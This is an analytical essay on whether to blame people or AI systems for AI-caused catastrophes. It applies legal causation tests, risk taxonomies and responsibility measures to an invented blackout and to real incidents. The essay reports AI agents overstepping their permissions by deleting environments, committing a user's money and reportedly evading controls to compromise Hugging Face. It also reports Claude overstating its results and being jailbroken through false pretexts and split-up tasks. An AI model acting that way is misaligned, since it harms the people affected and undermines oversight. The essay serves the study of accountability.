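# How blaming people or machines for an AI catastrophe changes safety policy

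## What it means to blame a catastrophe on people or on machines

When a person directs a partly autonomous AI system and a disaster follows, an investigator can treat either a person's decision or the system's own behaviour as the main cause. The first is called human attribution and the second machine attribution. The choice affects safety policy because regulators and companies tend to vet users and prosecute offenders if they blame people, and to retrain models and narrow their permissions if they blame machines. Tort law, the philosophy of causation and research on AI safety all bear on how to choose between the two, and on whether to choose at all.

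In an invented case, an electricity company gives an AI system routine work on the software that controls its grid. On a hot afternoon, an engineer tells the system to clear a fault quickly and switches off the prompt that would have made it wait for approval. The system chooses to delete the whole control environment and rebuild it from scratch. The rebuild fails, a region loses power for six days, and people die in hospitals and overheated flats.

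An inquiry could correctly blame the blackout on "operator error", because a person could have seen the deletion coming and refused it if the prompt had been on. It could also correctly blame "AI failure", because the engineer asked for a repair and the AI system chose the deletion. The blackout is a mixed-causation case because it needed both a human decision and a choice by the AI system.

A similar but smaller case occurred in December 2025, when a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times had reported that Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, decided by itself to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon denied the report and blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, "not AI". Both accounts could be true, because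 loose permissions would let a coding tool delete something important. A senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder pointed to both people and AI in the company's recent AI outages, saying that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the results were "small but entirely foreseeable".

### Agents, the people behind them, and four labels

Kiro is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools with limited supervision. With such systems, as *AI Agents are not ready* puts it, "the human specifies ends, and the system chooses means". *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes the resulting gap, in which people authorise a task, the agent picks the individual operations, and the harm comes later. A log might show forty-seven sensible approvals but not where the sequence was heading, so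 a user can agree to every step without agreeing to the result.

An agent has a developer, who builds the AI system, a deployer, who puts it into service, and a user, who gives it instructions. One firm may be all three, as Amazon was with Kiro. In the blackout, the electricity company is the deployer, its engineer is the user, and the developer is probably a laboratory that doesn't know about either of them. Human attribution therefore leaves open which of these parties is to blame.

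Writers on AI risk mostly use four labels for the harm itself. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system; the blackout would be misuse if the engineer had wanted it. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals, or chooses means, that its developer and user did not want. An accident is unintended harm caused by error or malfunction. Structural risk comes from incentives and relations among many actors rather than from one actor's intent or one system's fault. The blackout would fit this label if every electricity company had dropped its approval prompts to keep up with the others.

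Papers draw these lines in different places. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, counts harm as misalignment only if the system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent. If the system did not know, the harm is a mistake. The blackout's category then depends on what the agent "knew" about the rebuild, which an inquiry may struggle to establish. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) instead classifies harm by whether the operator's intent was benign or malicious. If an outsider hides instructions in a web page that redirect a well-meaning operator's agent (an attack called prompt injection), the taxonomy counts the result as unintentional harm, even though the outsider intended it. An analyst therefore has to specify whose intention counts before calling a harm intended or unintended.

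### Three questions that one attribution cannot answer

Much confusion comes from using a single attribution to settle what caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, and where prevention would work best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls cause a "multi-purpose tool", and the purposes it lists correspond closely to these questions: explaining an event by earlier conditions, determining how far someone is responsible for an outcome, and predicting what will happen if certain conditions are present together.

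In the blackout, the questions of cause, blame and prevention have different answers. Any account of the cause should include both the missing prompt and the deletion. Nobody can fine or imprison the agent, and the engineer may deserve less blame than a manager who demanded speed or a developer who sold the agent as fit for the job. The best preventive measure might not depend on who was at fault. A tested copy of the control environment, stored where the agent could not reach it, would have cut the outage from six days to an hour or two, and it would work equally well against a careless engineer, a saboteur or a defective model.

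Philosophers use the term causal selection for singling out one of several conditions as "the" cause. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, gives the example of a fire that needs both dry leaves and a lightning strike. People name the lightning because it is rare and dry leaves are common. One explanation, which Woodward takes seriously, is that the selected cause is the best place to intervene. It often is, but he points out that lightning is hard to do anything about, and a forester who wants fewer fires will clear the leaves. An inquiry that names the agent as the cause of the blackout has identified the unusual condition, but it still has to show that changing the agent is the way to prevent the next blackout.

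Blaming the wrong cause can waste money, and it can also increase risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI systems with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully serves whoever directs it will also serve a terrorist. They hold that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. But if they are right about current techniques, a regulator who treats a catastrophe caused by both people and machines as purely a machine failure could reduce the risk of misalignment while increasing the risk of misuse.

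### How the argument over the labels developed

By 2019 analysts commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. "Accident" covered any harm from a system that behaved in unintended ways, including much of what is now called misalignment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both labels draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of culprits. The chain is usually longer, and some of the better opportunities to break it come earlier.

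Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. A better vision system would not have helped much, and a different engineer in the same job might well have made the same choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

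Company policy may also have contributed to the AWS outage. Huang writes that weeks earlier, Amazon had set a target for its engineers to use the company's AI coding tool for at least 80 percent of their weekly work. Nobody has shown that the target led to the outage, but if it did, "user error" and "AI" both poorly describe what Amazon ought to change.

The idea of structural risk can be stretched to cover everything, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, tries to limit it. The post treats structure as a perspective on any risk, so the Uber crash can be partly an accident and also have structural causes. On that reading, it makes sense to ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk, but not what share of AI risk is structural.

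Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes a catastrophe to which both of those labels apply and neither is enough alone. Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy, which will determine whether his business thrives or struggles. He suspects that if everyone keeps making such choices, these systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys it anyway. The systems turn out to pursue only the nominal success of certain businesses, and they eventually put all the resources of the universe into it. This looks like misalignment because the machines' values win, but it also looks like misuse because Bob and people like him knowingly chose the outcome. The lawmakers who left the choice to Bob may have blundered as well. Grace concludes that the disaster required both Bob's misuse and the AI's misalignment, and she considers it a natural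 way for an economy to destroy the future rather than a curiosity.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, turned the matter of whose choices produce an outcome into a full taxonomy. They borrow from safety engineering the fault tree, a diagram whose branches must between them cover every way to fail. At the branches the analyst asks whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. Six types come out:

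- diffusion of responsibility, where no one in particular is answerable (in the 2010 "flash crash", trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes);
- effects bigger than the creators expected;
- effects worse than the creators expected;
- wilful indifference on the creators' part;
- weaponisation by criminals;
- weaponisation by states.

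Critch and Russell admit that covering every case proves little about a taxonomy's value, since sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would leave none out. A taxonomy has to reveal new risks or point to useful interventions. Theirs does this for wilful indifference, in which a company learns of a harm and carries on. Such cases did not fit properly under either accident or misuse. The taxonomy helps less with the blackout, because most of its types depend on what the technology's creators intended, and the engineer who switched off the prompt was not one of them.

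### Krueger's attack and the replies to it

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger asks people to stop using the two terms without caveats ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He argues that "accident" absolves the people who research, build and deploy the technology, when they should have known better. He also objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain who gets exactly what he wanted, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects somewhat selfish people to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

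Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, replied that some such distinction is necessary to separate an AI that kills everyone because the people who switched it on wanted that from one that kills everyone although they did not. He complained that newcomers tend to hear every warning about AI as a warning about bad users, even after he has told them twenty-five times that he means something else. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind doubted that the word "accident" excuses anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounds more as if no one in particular had done wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

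Krueger and Byrnes were largely answering different questions. Krueger was worried about blame, while Byrnes wanted to explain a causal mechanism to people who had never considered it. A third commenter, zeshen, brought up prevention, saying that mistaking a real gun for a prop calls for safety protocols, a school shooting for laws and security, and a war for better international relations. Byrnes came to agree that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy for AI catastrophe. In his example, two countries fight with AI systems on both sides and humanity dies in the crossfire, though nobody misuses AI by his definition and no system does anything its designers didn't want. Krueger said that he objected mainly to using the two words as a pair. A catastrophe that nobody wanted isn't necessarily an innocent accident, but an analyst still needs to record whether anyone wanted the harm, because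 deterring a person who wants a disaster is a different job from correcting a system that nobody wanted to misbehave.

The law distinguishes degrees of responsibility between intent and accident. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* ranks the full range: intent, oblique intent (the person knew the side effect would happen), recklessness (they knew it might happen), negligence (they should have known it might happen) and accident (they could not have been expected to know). If Bob is as sure of the outcome as Grace supposes, he has oblique intent. The engineer in the blackout is reckless or negligent, depending on what he knew about how the agent tended to behave.

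Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word "rogue" excuses companies such as OpenAI from blame, because AI cannot take independent actions and nobody appears to have restricted the agents in question from breaking into outside servers. It is hard to accept that systems that choose their own means cannot act independently. But the argument about blame doesn't depend on that claim, because a company that gives an agent room to do damage can be answerable for the damage even if the agent chose the method.

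Researchers still sort AI risks into categories. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of AI risks, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide them by causal responsibility into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks to find intervention points, though they acknowledge that most real risks will combine the categories. Shah and colleagues likewise group risks by the measures that address them. They give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and advise starting with the measures for each component in such mixed cases. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly defend the separation, arguing that although the mechanisms can interact, they need not share causes or call for the same safeguards.

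### The order of work

An analyst with a mixed case should keep separate the questions of cause, blame and prevention for as long as possible, and work in this order.

1. Set out the causal chain from the earliest relevant decision to the harm, and test which links were necessary.
2. Apply the legal limits on responsibility, chiefly proximate cause, and divide liability among developer, deployer and user.
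3. Classify the event under the statutes and incident databases that apply to it, noting where their categories force a choice.
4. Check that classification against the known biases in how people assign cause.
5. Work out which measures human attribution prescribes, and which it leaves out.
6. Do the same for machine attribution.
7. Choose measures by how well they would break the chain, whichever label they come from.
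8. Try the procedure on a documented case, such as the July 2026 attack in which, as Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, recounts, OpenAI's systems evaded technical controls during cybersecurity evaluations and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
9. Decide, with the results in hand, whether the division between human and machine causes did any useful work.

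## Setting out the causal chain and testing which links were necessary

An investigator first lists the decisions and actions that led to the harm, in the order they happened. For each link, the investigator should record who set the goal, who chose the means, who carried out the step, who could have stopped it, and what each of them knew at the time. The record should not yet include terms such as "operator error", because they are conclusions that the evidence may not support.

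In the blackout, the chain starts well before the hot afternoon. The developer sold an agent whose approval prompt an engineer could switch off. The electricity company gave the agent permission to delete the control environment and kept no tested copy beyond its reach. The engineer's instruction, the deletion and the failed rebuild come only after that. The entry for the deletion might look like this:

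- Goal: the engineer, who wanted the fault cleared.
- Means: the agent, which chose to delete and rebuild.
- Execution: the agent.
- Able to stop it: the engineer, by leaving the prompt on, and the company, by withholding permission to delete.
- Knowledge: the engineer knew the prompt was off, but he may not have known that the agent sometimes rebuilt systems from scratch. The agent had its instructions and the company's files, which may not have covered the effect on the grid.

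The list of people who could have stopped a step in the causal chain can grow without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the absurd example that the Spanish Armada lost partly because no Martian spaceships came to help it. Anglo-American law usually holds people liable for failing to prevent a harm only if they had a particular status, had taken on the task, or had created the danger. An investigator can borrow that rule and list only people who could have stopped the step and met one of these conditions.

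Leaving a factor out of the causal record can be worse than including too many. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that nobody can use a model with no variable for smoking to conclude that smoking caused a man's lung cancer. Similarly, an inquiry into the 2018 Uber crash that left out the disabled emergency brake would have blamed the vision system.

Most of the evidence for these entries will come from logs. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts treat the interaction log, the saved sequence of instructions and agent actions, as the primary evidence when an agent causes harm. The alternatives are weak because it is hard to prove what a person meant by a vague instruction, and researchers cannot yet interpret a neural network's internal workings reliably enough for a court. The investigator reads the log to find where the agent departed from the task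 the person had authorised.

In one of Yao's cases, which the New York Times reported in March 2026, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. The man couldn't pay, and he spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the approach to the organisers, so the link to examine is the agent's decision to commit his money without asking him.

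### Grading autonomy by stage

The entries for goal and means also show how much autonomy the AI system had. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, use three grades in their experiments on how people assign cause:

| Grade | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the means | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Human | Human | A user tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts |
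| Medium | Human | AI | A user tells it to make money, and it decides to hack bank accounts |
| High | AI | AI | It decides that money would increase its influence, and hacks bank accounts to get it |

Each of these stories has one grade throughout, but a real incident may pass through several. Yao therefore classifies each stage of an interaction, because a single grade for the whole incident would not show when control shifted from people to the agent. For example, an agent might follow exact instructions in the morning, choose its own means at noon, and be pursuing something nobody asked for by evening.

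Investigators also need a fixed definition of the goal to assign these grades. Deleting the control environment was a means of clearing the fault, but it was also a goal that the agent pursued through many smaller commands. An investigator will grade the agent medium if they treat the deletion as a means, and high if they treat it as a goal. The sensible rule is to define the goal as the person stated it when handing over the task, and to keep that definition for the whole chain.

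Sometimes the AI system supplies the plan and a person carries it out. Yao's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The three grades cover who decided but not who acted, so the record needs a separate entry for execution.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its AI coding tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a handful of them. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives enough detail to fill in most of the record.

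| Stage | Goal | Means | Execution | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Operators | Operators | Operators | The choice itself |
| Surveying the targets' systems | Operators | Claude | Claude | Approval before any break-in |
| Breaking in | Operators | Claude | Claude | Review of findings and approval to proceed |
| Going further with stolen credentials | Operators | Claude | Claude | Authorisation to use them, and to enter especially sensitive systems |
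| Collecting and sorting data | Operators | Claude | Claude | Final decision on what to take and keep |

The first stage involved low autonomy and the others medium autonomy. None involved high autonomy, because nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude wanted the data for its own purposes.

The operators knew what the campaign was for, but they told Claude that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm on defensive tests, and they split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful work and could have cut off the accounts at any time, but it did not know about the campaign until its monitoring detected the activity. It then banned accounts as it found them over about ten days.

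Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tactical work on its own, and that humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. Working time was split similarly in two examples from the report. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in both was between about 1 and 14 percent.

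Counting strategic choices gives the opposite result, that the campaign was entirely human. In a summary published with the report, Anthropic says that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign. They picked the victims and decided when to go from looking to breaking in and what to steal.

Both counts are accurate, and neither measures how much anyone caused. The share of work shows how much labour the attackers saved, which is important for estimating how many groups could now run such a campaign. But it depends on how finely the attackers divided the tasks. If they had split each task in two, the number of machine steps would have doubled without any change to the attack. The count of decisions includes only the points at which people stepped in, so it was almost certain to show people making the decisions. Claude also judged which stolen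 data had the most intelligence value, which an analyst could reasonably call a strategic choice.

The model's errors also distort the figures. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. A more reliable model would have reduced the human share of the effort without making the operators less responsible for the attack.

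### The but-for test

The investigator needs to test each link separately, because counting the steps does not show which ones mattered. Under the usual legal test, an act is a factual cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Doull v. Foster* (2021) shows how the test can remove someone from the chain. A nurse practitioner negligently failed to diagnose a blockage in the arteries of a patient's lungs, and the patient later died. A defence expert testified that the disease was so advanced that an earlier diagnosis would have changed nothing. The jury found negligence but no causation, and the defendants were not liable. An inquiry into the blackout may likewise find that the electricity company broke a staff training rule, but that better training would not have prevented the blackout.

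The court also rejected as mistaken the belief that a harm can have only one but-for cause, since it can have any number. Amazon's claim that its December 2025 outage was "user error" and "not AI" seems to rest on the same mistake. Even if the outage required loose permissions, the tool's decision may have been necessary too.

To apply the test, the investigator has to describe events that never happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difficulty with a defendant who destroys a life preserver on a tugboat. A crewman later falls overboard and drowns. The life preserver could have saved him only if someone had thought of it, thrown it in time, and thrown it far enough. The approval prompt in the blackout presents the same difficulty. It would have prevented the deletion only if the engineer had read it and refused, and a man in a hurry might have clicked "yes". The best evidence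 is probably his record of how often he had refused such requests before and how long he usually took to answer them.

The description of the imagined world must also specify what replaces the thing removed. Without the operators, there would have been no espionage campaign. "Without Claude" is less clear:

- If human hackers had done the work, they might still have broken into some of the targets, but Anthropic thinks the work would have taken a human team vast amounts of time.
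- If the operators had used another company's model, much the same might have happened, since Anthropic believes the case probably reflects how leading models in general behave.
- If Claude had refused, the outcome would have depended on which of these the operators tried next.

The answer also depends on how the harm is described. Claude was almost certainly necessary for those intrusions to happen at that speed in September 2025, but the group might eventually have got into one of the thirty organisations without it. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal law, favours the narrower description, which means asking whether the harm would otherwise have happened exactly as it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that with enough detail, everything becomes a cause of everything else. An investigator should therefore write down the replacement and the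 description of the harm before running the test, and change them only for a stated reason.

### When either cause was enough

The but-for test fails when two causes were each sufficient to produce the harm. The classic case is *Anderson*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court (1920) decided after fires swept through the north of the state in the dry autumn of 1918. A landowner blamed a railway's locomotives for the fire that destroyed his property. The railway wanted the jury told that it was not liable if its fire had merged with others that nobody was responsible for and that could have done the same damage alone. The court rejected that rule, under which a railway whose fire could have destroyed the property by itself would pay nothing simply because another such fire joined it.

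The same thing could happen with an AI system. Suppose that in the same minute the agent deletes the control environment, a saboteur using a stolen password also sends a command to wipe it, and either command alone would have been enough to cut the power. If either one had not acted, the region would still have lost power, so the but-for test implies that neither caused the blackout.

The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test solves this problem. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, the legal scholar Richard Wright set it out in 1985, building on earlier work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie. Under the test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without the act.

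For the blackout with a saboteur, the investigator first leaves the saboteur out. The agent's command, the lack of a backup and the grid's dependence on the control environment are together enough for a blackout. Without the agent's command, the other conditions are not enough, so the agent was a cause. The same test shows that the saboteur was also a cause. If the saboteur had struck an hour later, however, the environment would already have been gone. Any sufficient set containing the saboteur's command would have to include an environment that still existed, and this condition would not have been met, so the late command would not have been a cause.

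Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, argue that the law should generally use the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test because the but-for test is inadequate. For most AI incidents, applying NESS is unnecessary. The two tests agree if both the human decision and the machine's choice were needed for the outcome, as the definition of a mixed-causation case requires.

The NESS test is particularly weak for AI agents because it requires an act to be a necessary part of a set of conditions that guarantees the harm. An agent given the same instruction twice may delete the environment once and patch the fault the next time. The engineer's instruction and the missing prompt therefore don't guarantee the harm until the agent has chosen what to do. One solution is to ask whether an act was necessary for the harm to have been as likely as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes courts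 as in effect doing this when nobody can prove what would otherwise have happened.

American courts have also used the substantial-factor test, under which a defendant's act is a cause if it was a substantial factor in producing the harm. The judge in *Anderson* had given the jury a similar instruction. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that summarises the common law, then put the test in its first two Restatements of Torts to deal with merged fires. But the Restatements also used the phrase for negligence cases in general, and courts began to apply it whenever a harm had several possible causes.

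In *Doull*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court called the substantial-factor test unnecessarily confusing and abandoned it, though it did not decide whether to do so in asbestos and other toxic-exposure cases. It thought the word "substantial" might lead a jury to excuse someone whose act was necessary but seemed small, or to find someone liable whose carelessness was substantial but had no effect. Tory Weigand, who represented the defendants in *Doull*, repeats another scholar's remark that the substantial-factor test is closer to an incantation than a test. The court kept an exception for cases where each of several causes was enough to produce the harm, and it uses the example of the two fires to explain the exception to juries. A Massachusetts jury instruction revised in May 2024, *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), follows *Doull* and uses the but-for test.

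The substantial-factor test is especially unhelpful in a dispute over whether to blame people or machines, because an investigator who already thinks of AI as a mere tool will find the engineer's decision substantial, and one who fears AI will find the deletion substantial. It is better to use the but-for test first, and the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test where two causes were each enough to cause the harm.

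Halpern's formal models make it easy to see whether either cause was enough or both were needed. In his forest-fire example, *L* is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it doesn't, and *M* is 1 if an arsonist drops a match and 0 otherwise. If either is enough to start a fire, the fire's value is max(*L*, *M*), the larger of the two. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the value is min(*L*, *M*), the smaller. When lightning strikes and the arsonist drops a match, the forest burns in both models, but removing the match prevents the fire only in the second. Halpern considers it an advantage that people who disagree about the cause must argue about which model fits the world. For the blackout, that means arguing about how the control software worked, which engineers can test.

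### Degrees of responsibility

These tests give a yes or a no. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern offer a number. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that one would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. Anything that is not a cause gets 0.

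Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

Suppose that the electricity company's agent can delete the control environment if either of two supervisors approves, and both do. Each approval would be necessary only if the other were removed, so each supervisor has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the software had required both approvals, each supervisor would have a degree of 1. The supervisors act the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the software's design.

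These degrees measure how close each cause came to being decisive, not its share of the outcome, so they need not add up to 1. They total 6 in the close election and about 1.8 in the landslide. In the original blackout, the disabled prompt and the agent's choice were both necessary, so each has a degree of 1, for a total of 2.

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the person should have expected, given what they knew or, for legal purposes, ought to have known. In their example, one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. This difference between responsibility and blame is one reason to record what each party knew at every link in the causal chain. Chockler and Halpern accept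 that their measures leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter to moral judgment.

### Apportioning culpability with a graph

A more recent proposal tries to include fault directly. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts draw a graph of an incident, with a node for each person, company and AI agent and an arrow for each influence of one on another. Each arrow has a label describing the interaction and a weight of heavy, moderate or light for its legal significance.

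The weight depends on three features of the AI system that they treat as evidence about the people behind it. What the system pursues is evidence of what those people intended, what it could predict is evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. Because an AI agent cannot be sued, they trace the causal links back through it to someone who can be.

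The paper uses an invented agent called CreatorBot as an example. A user asks it for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. If the developer rewarded CreatorBot mainly for gathering data quickly, ignored logged warnings about infringement, and installed only a simple list of blocked sites, the developer's arrow in the causal chain is heavy. The user's arrow is light if the request was innocent. If the user told CreatorBot to get around a competitor's access restrictions, the user's arrow is also heavy, and the developer's may remain heavy.

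In the espionage campaign, the causal link from the operators to Claude would carry heavy weight on any view. The link from Anthropic to Claude is harder to weigh. Mukherjee and Chang regard safeguards that users can easily trick as evidence of poor care, and the operators got past Claude's safeguards by lying to it. But Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, and eventually caught the campaign through its monitoring. A court would want to know whether a stronger safeguard was feasible in 2025 and what it would have stopped.

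The graph is useful for organising evidence for a trial, but its weights measure fault more than causation. A developer that took every reasonable precaution could get an arrow with a low weight even if the harm would have been impossible without its model. Because the method always traces fault back to a person or a company, it cannot produce machine attribution. That makes sense for deciding who should pay, but someone trying to prevent the next incident would still have to examine the causal chain, including what the agent chose to do.

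### Why the shares can add up to 194 percent

Even with perfect information, there may be no correct way to divide a catastrophe into a human part and a machine part. Suppose analysts know the yearly risk of some catastrophe under four conditions. The figures are invented.

| | No autonomous agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious user | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Malicious user | 0.1% | 5% |

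When the malicious user and the agent are both present, the risk is 5%. Removing the user lowers it to 0.2%, a 96% reduction, and removing the agent lowers it to 0.1%, a 98% reduction. One analyst could therefore truthfully attribute 96% of the risk to the user and another 98% to the agent, even though these shares add up to 194%.

Both analysts' arithmetic is correct. Alone, the user adds 0.09 percentage points to the background risk and the agent adds 0.19. If the two effects were additive, the risk with both present would be 0.29%. The other 4.71 points arise only when a malicious user has an autonomous agent to direct. Removing either one eliminates those points, so both analysts counted them.

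The order of events does not help either, because whichever comes last seems to be responsible for nearly everything. If the user comes first, the user adds 0.09 points and the agent adds 4.9. If the agent comes first, the agent adds 0.19 points and the user adds 4.8.

Game theorists have a well-known way to force a division, the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It gives each factor the average of what it adds over all the possible orders:

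- User: (0.09 + 4.8) / 2 = 2.445 points
- Agent: (0.19 + 4.9) / 2 = 2.545 points

These add up to 4.99 points, the whole increase over the background risk, with 49 percent assigned to the user and 51 percent to the agent. Most of this result comes from the rule used to divide the points, not from facts about the catastrophe. The Shapley value splits the 4.71 shared points equally because it treats the two factors symmetrically. Dividing the total in proportion to what each factor adds alone would assign 32 percent to the user and 68 percent to the agent. Both rules are consistent, and no further investigation of the catastrophe could show which is right.

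Judges faced a version of this problem long before AI. *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co*, a Wisconsin fire case, quotes an 1898 decision that each of two wrongdoers is liable for the whole loss when either's negligence alone would have caused it, because it is "impossible to apportion the damage". Courts that do assign percentages are dividing responsibility for paying, which they can do without believing that each party caused a separate part of the harm.

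A statement such as "60% human error" could mean that people contributed 60 percent of the cause, that human error was necessary in 60 percent of a set of incidents, or that removing human error would cut the risk by 60 percent. The machine's share must be 40 percent only under the first meaning. In a hundred incidents, for example, human error could have been necessary in sixty and a machine's choice in eighty, because both can be necessary in the same incident.

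Sixty percent would be a real share of the risk only if the malicious user always added 3 points and the agent always added 2, whether or not the other was present. The user would then account for 60 percent of the added risk in every order and under either rule. But because the agent would not be helping the user, these would be two separate dangers rather than a case of mixed causation.

For a mixed case, an investigator should report the risk under all four conditions, or as many as the evidence supports. "Removing the malicious user would cut the yearly risk from 5% to 0.2%, and removing the agent would cut it to 0.1%" is more useful to a regulator than "49% human", because the regulator can compare each reduction with the cost of achieving it.

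## Proximate cause and the division of liability

Courts require proximate cause as well as but-for cause before they hold a person liable. The blackout would not have happened if the electricity company had never hired the engineer, but no court would hold the company liable merely for hiring him. Under the American Law Institute's third Restatement of Torts, careless people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct careless.

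The Restatement's example is a hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child. This is careless because the child might shoot someone. If the child drops the gun and breaks a toe, the hunter isn't liable for that injury. Similarly, letting an AI agent delete a grid's control environment is careless because the agent might cut the power. Deaths in flats that overheat during the outage fall within that risk. If lightning struck a technician on the way to repair the system, the injury would fall outside it, even though the technician would otherwise have been at home.

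A plaintiff in an American negligence case must prove a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, factual cause, proximate cause and injury (Abungu, 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). Courts consider foreseeability under duty, breach and proximate cause. Judges decide whether there was a duty, and juries usually decide breach and proximate cause.

The best-known dispute over whether foreseeability belongs under duty or proximate cause is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, a bystander some distance away. Justice Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. Justice Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone and that a jury should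 consider foreseeability under proximate cause. For someone injured by an AI agent, the difference may determine whether a jury hears the case.

One harm can have several proximate causes, just as it can have several but-for causes. In the blackout, a court could find that the company's loose permissions, the engineer's decision to switch off the prompt and the developer's design were all proximate causes. The court has to decide this separately for each defendant, and finding one liable does not clear the others.

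### When someone else acts later

Defendants often argue that a later act was a superseding cause, which would relieve them of liability. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) describes how American courts have narrowed this defence. In *Watson*, an early twentieth-century Kentucky case, a railway carelessly derailed a tank car, and gasoline ran into a street and exploded. The court held that the railway would escape liability if the man who lit the gasoline had done so on purpose, but not if he had only been trying to light his cigar.

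Most courts now treat a deliberate act like any other later event and ask whether it was foreseeable. A crime does not relieve the earlier actor of liability if the risk of that crime was what made the earlier conduct careless. Otherwise, the law would require a precaution and then excuse its absence in the situation it was meant for. Kowert quotes Judge Posner's comparison with a zoo that lets a tiger escape and cannot avoid liability by blaming the tiger for the mauling.

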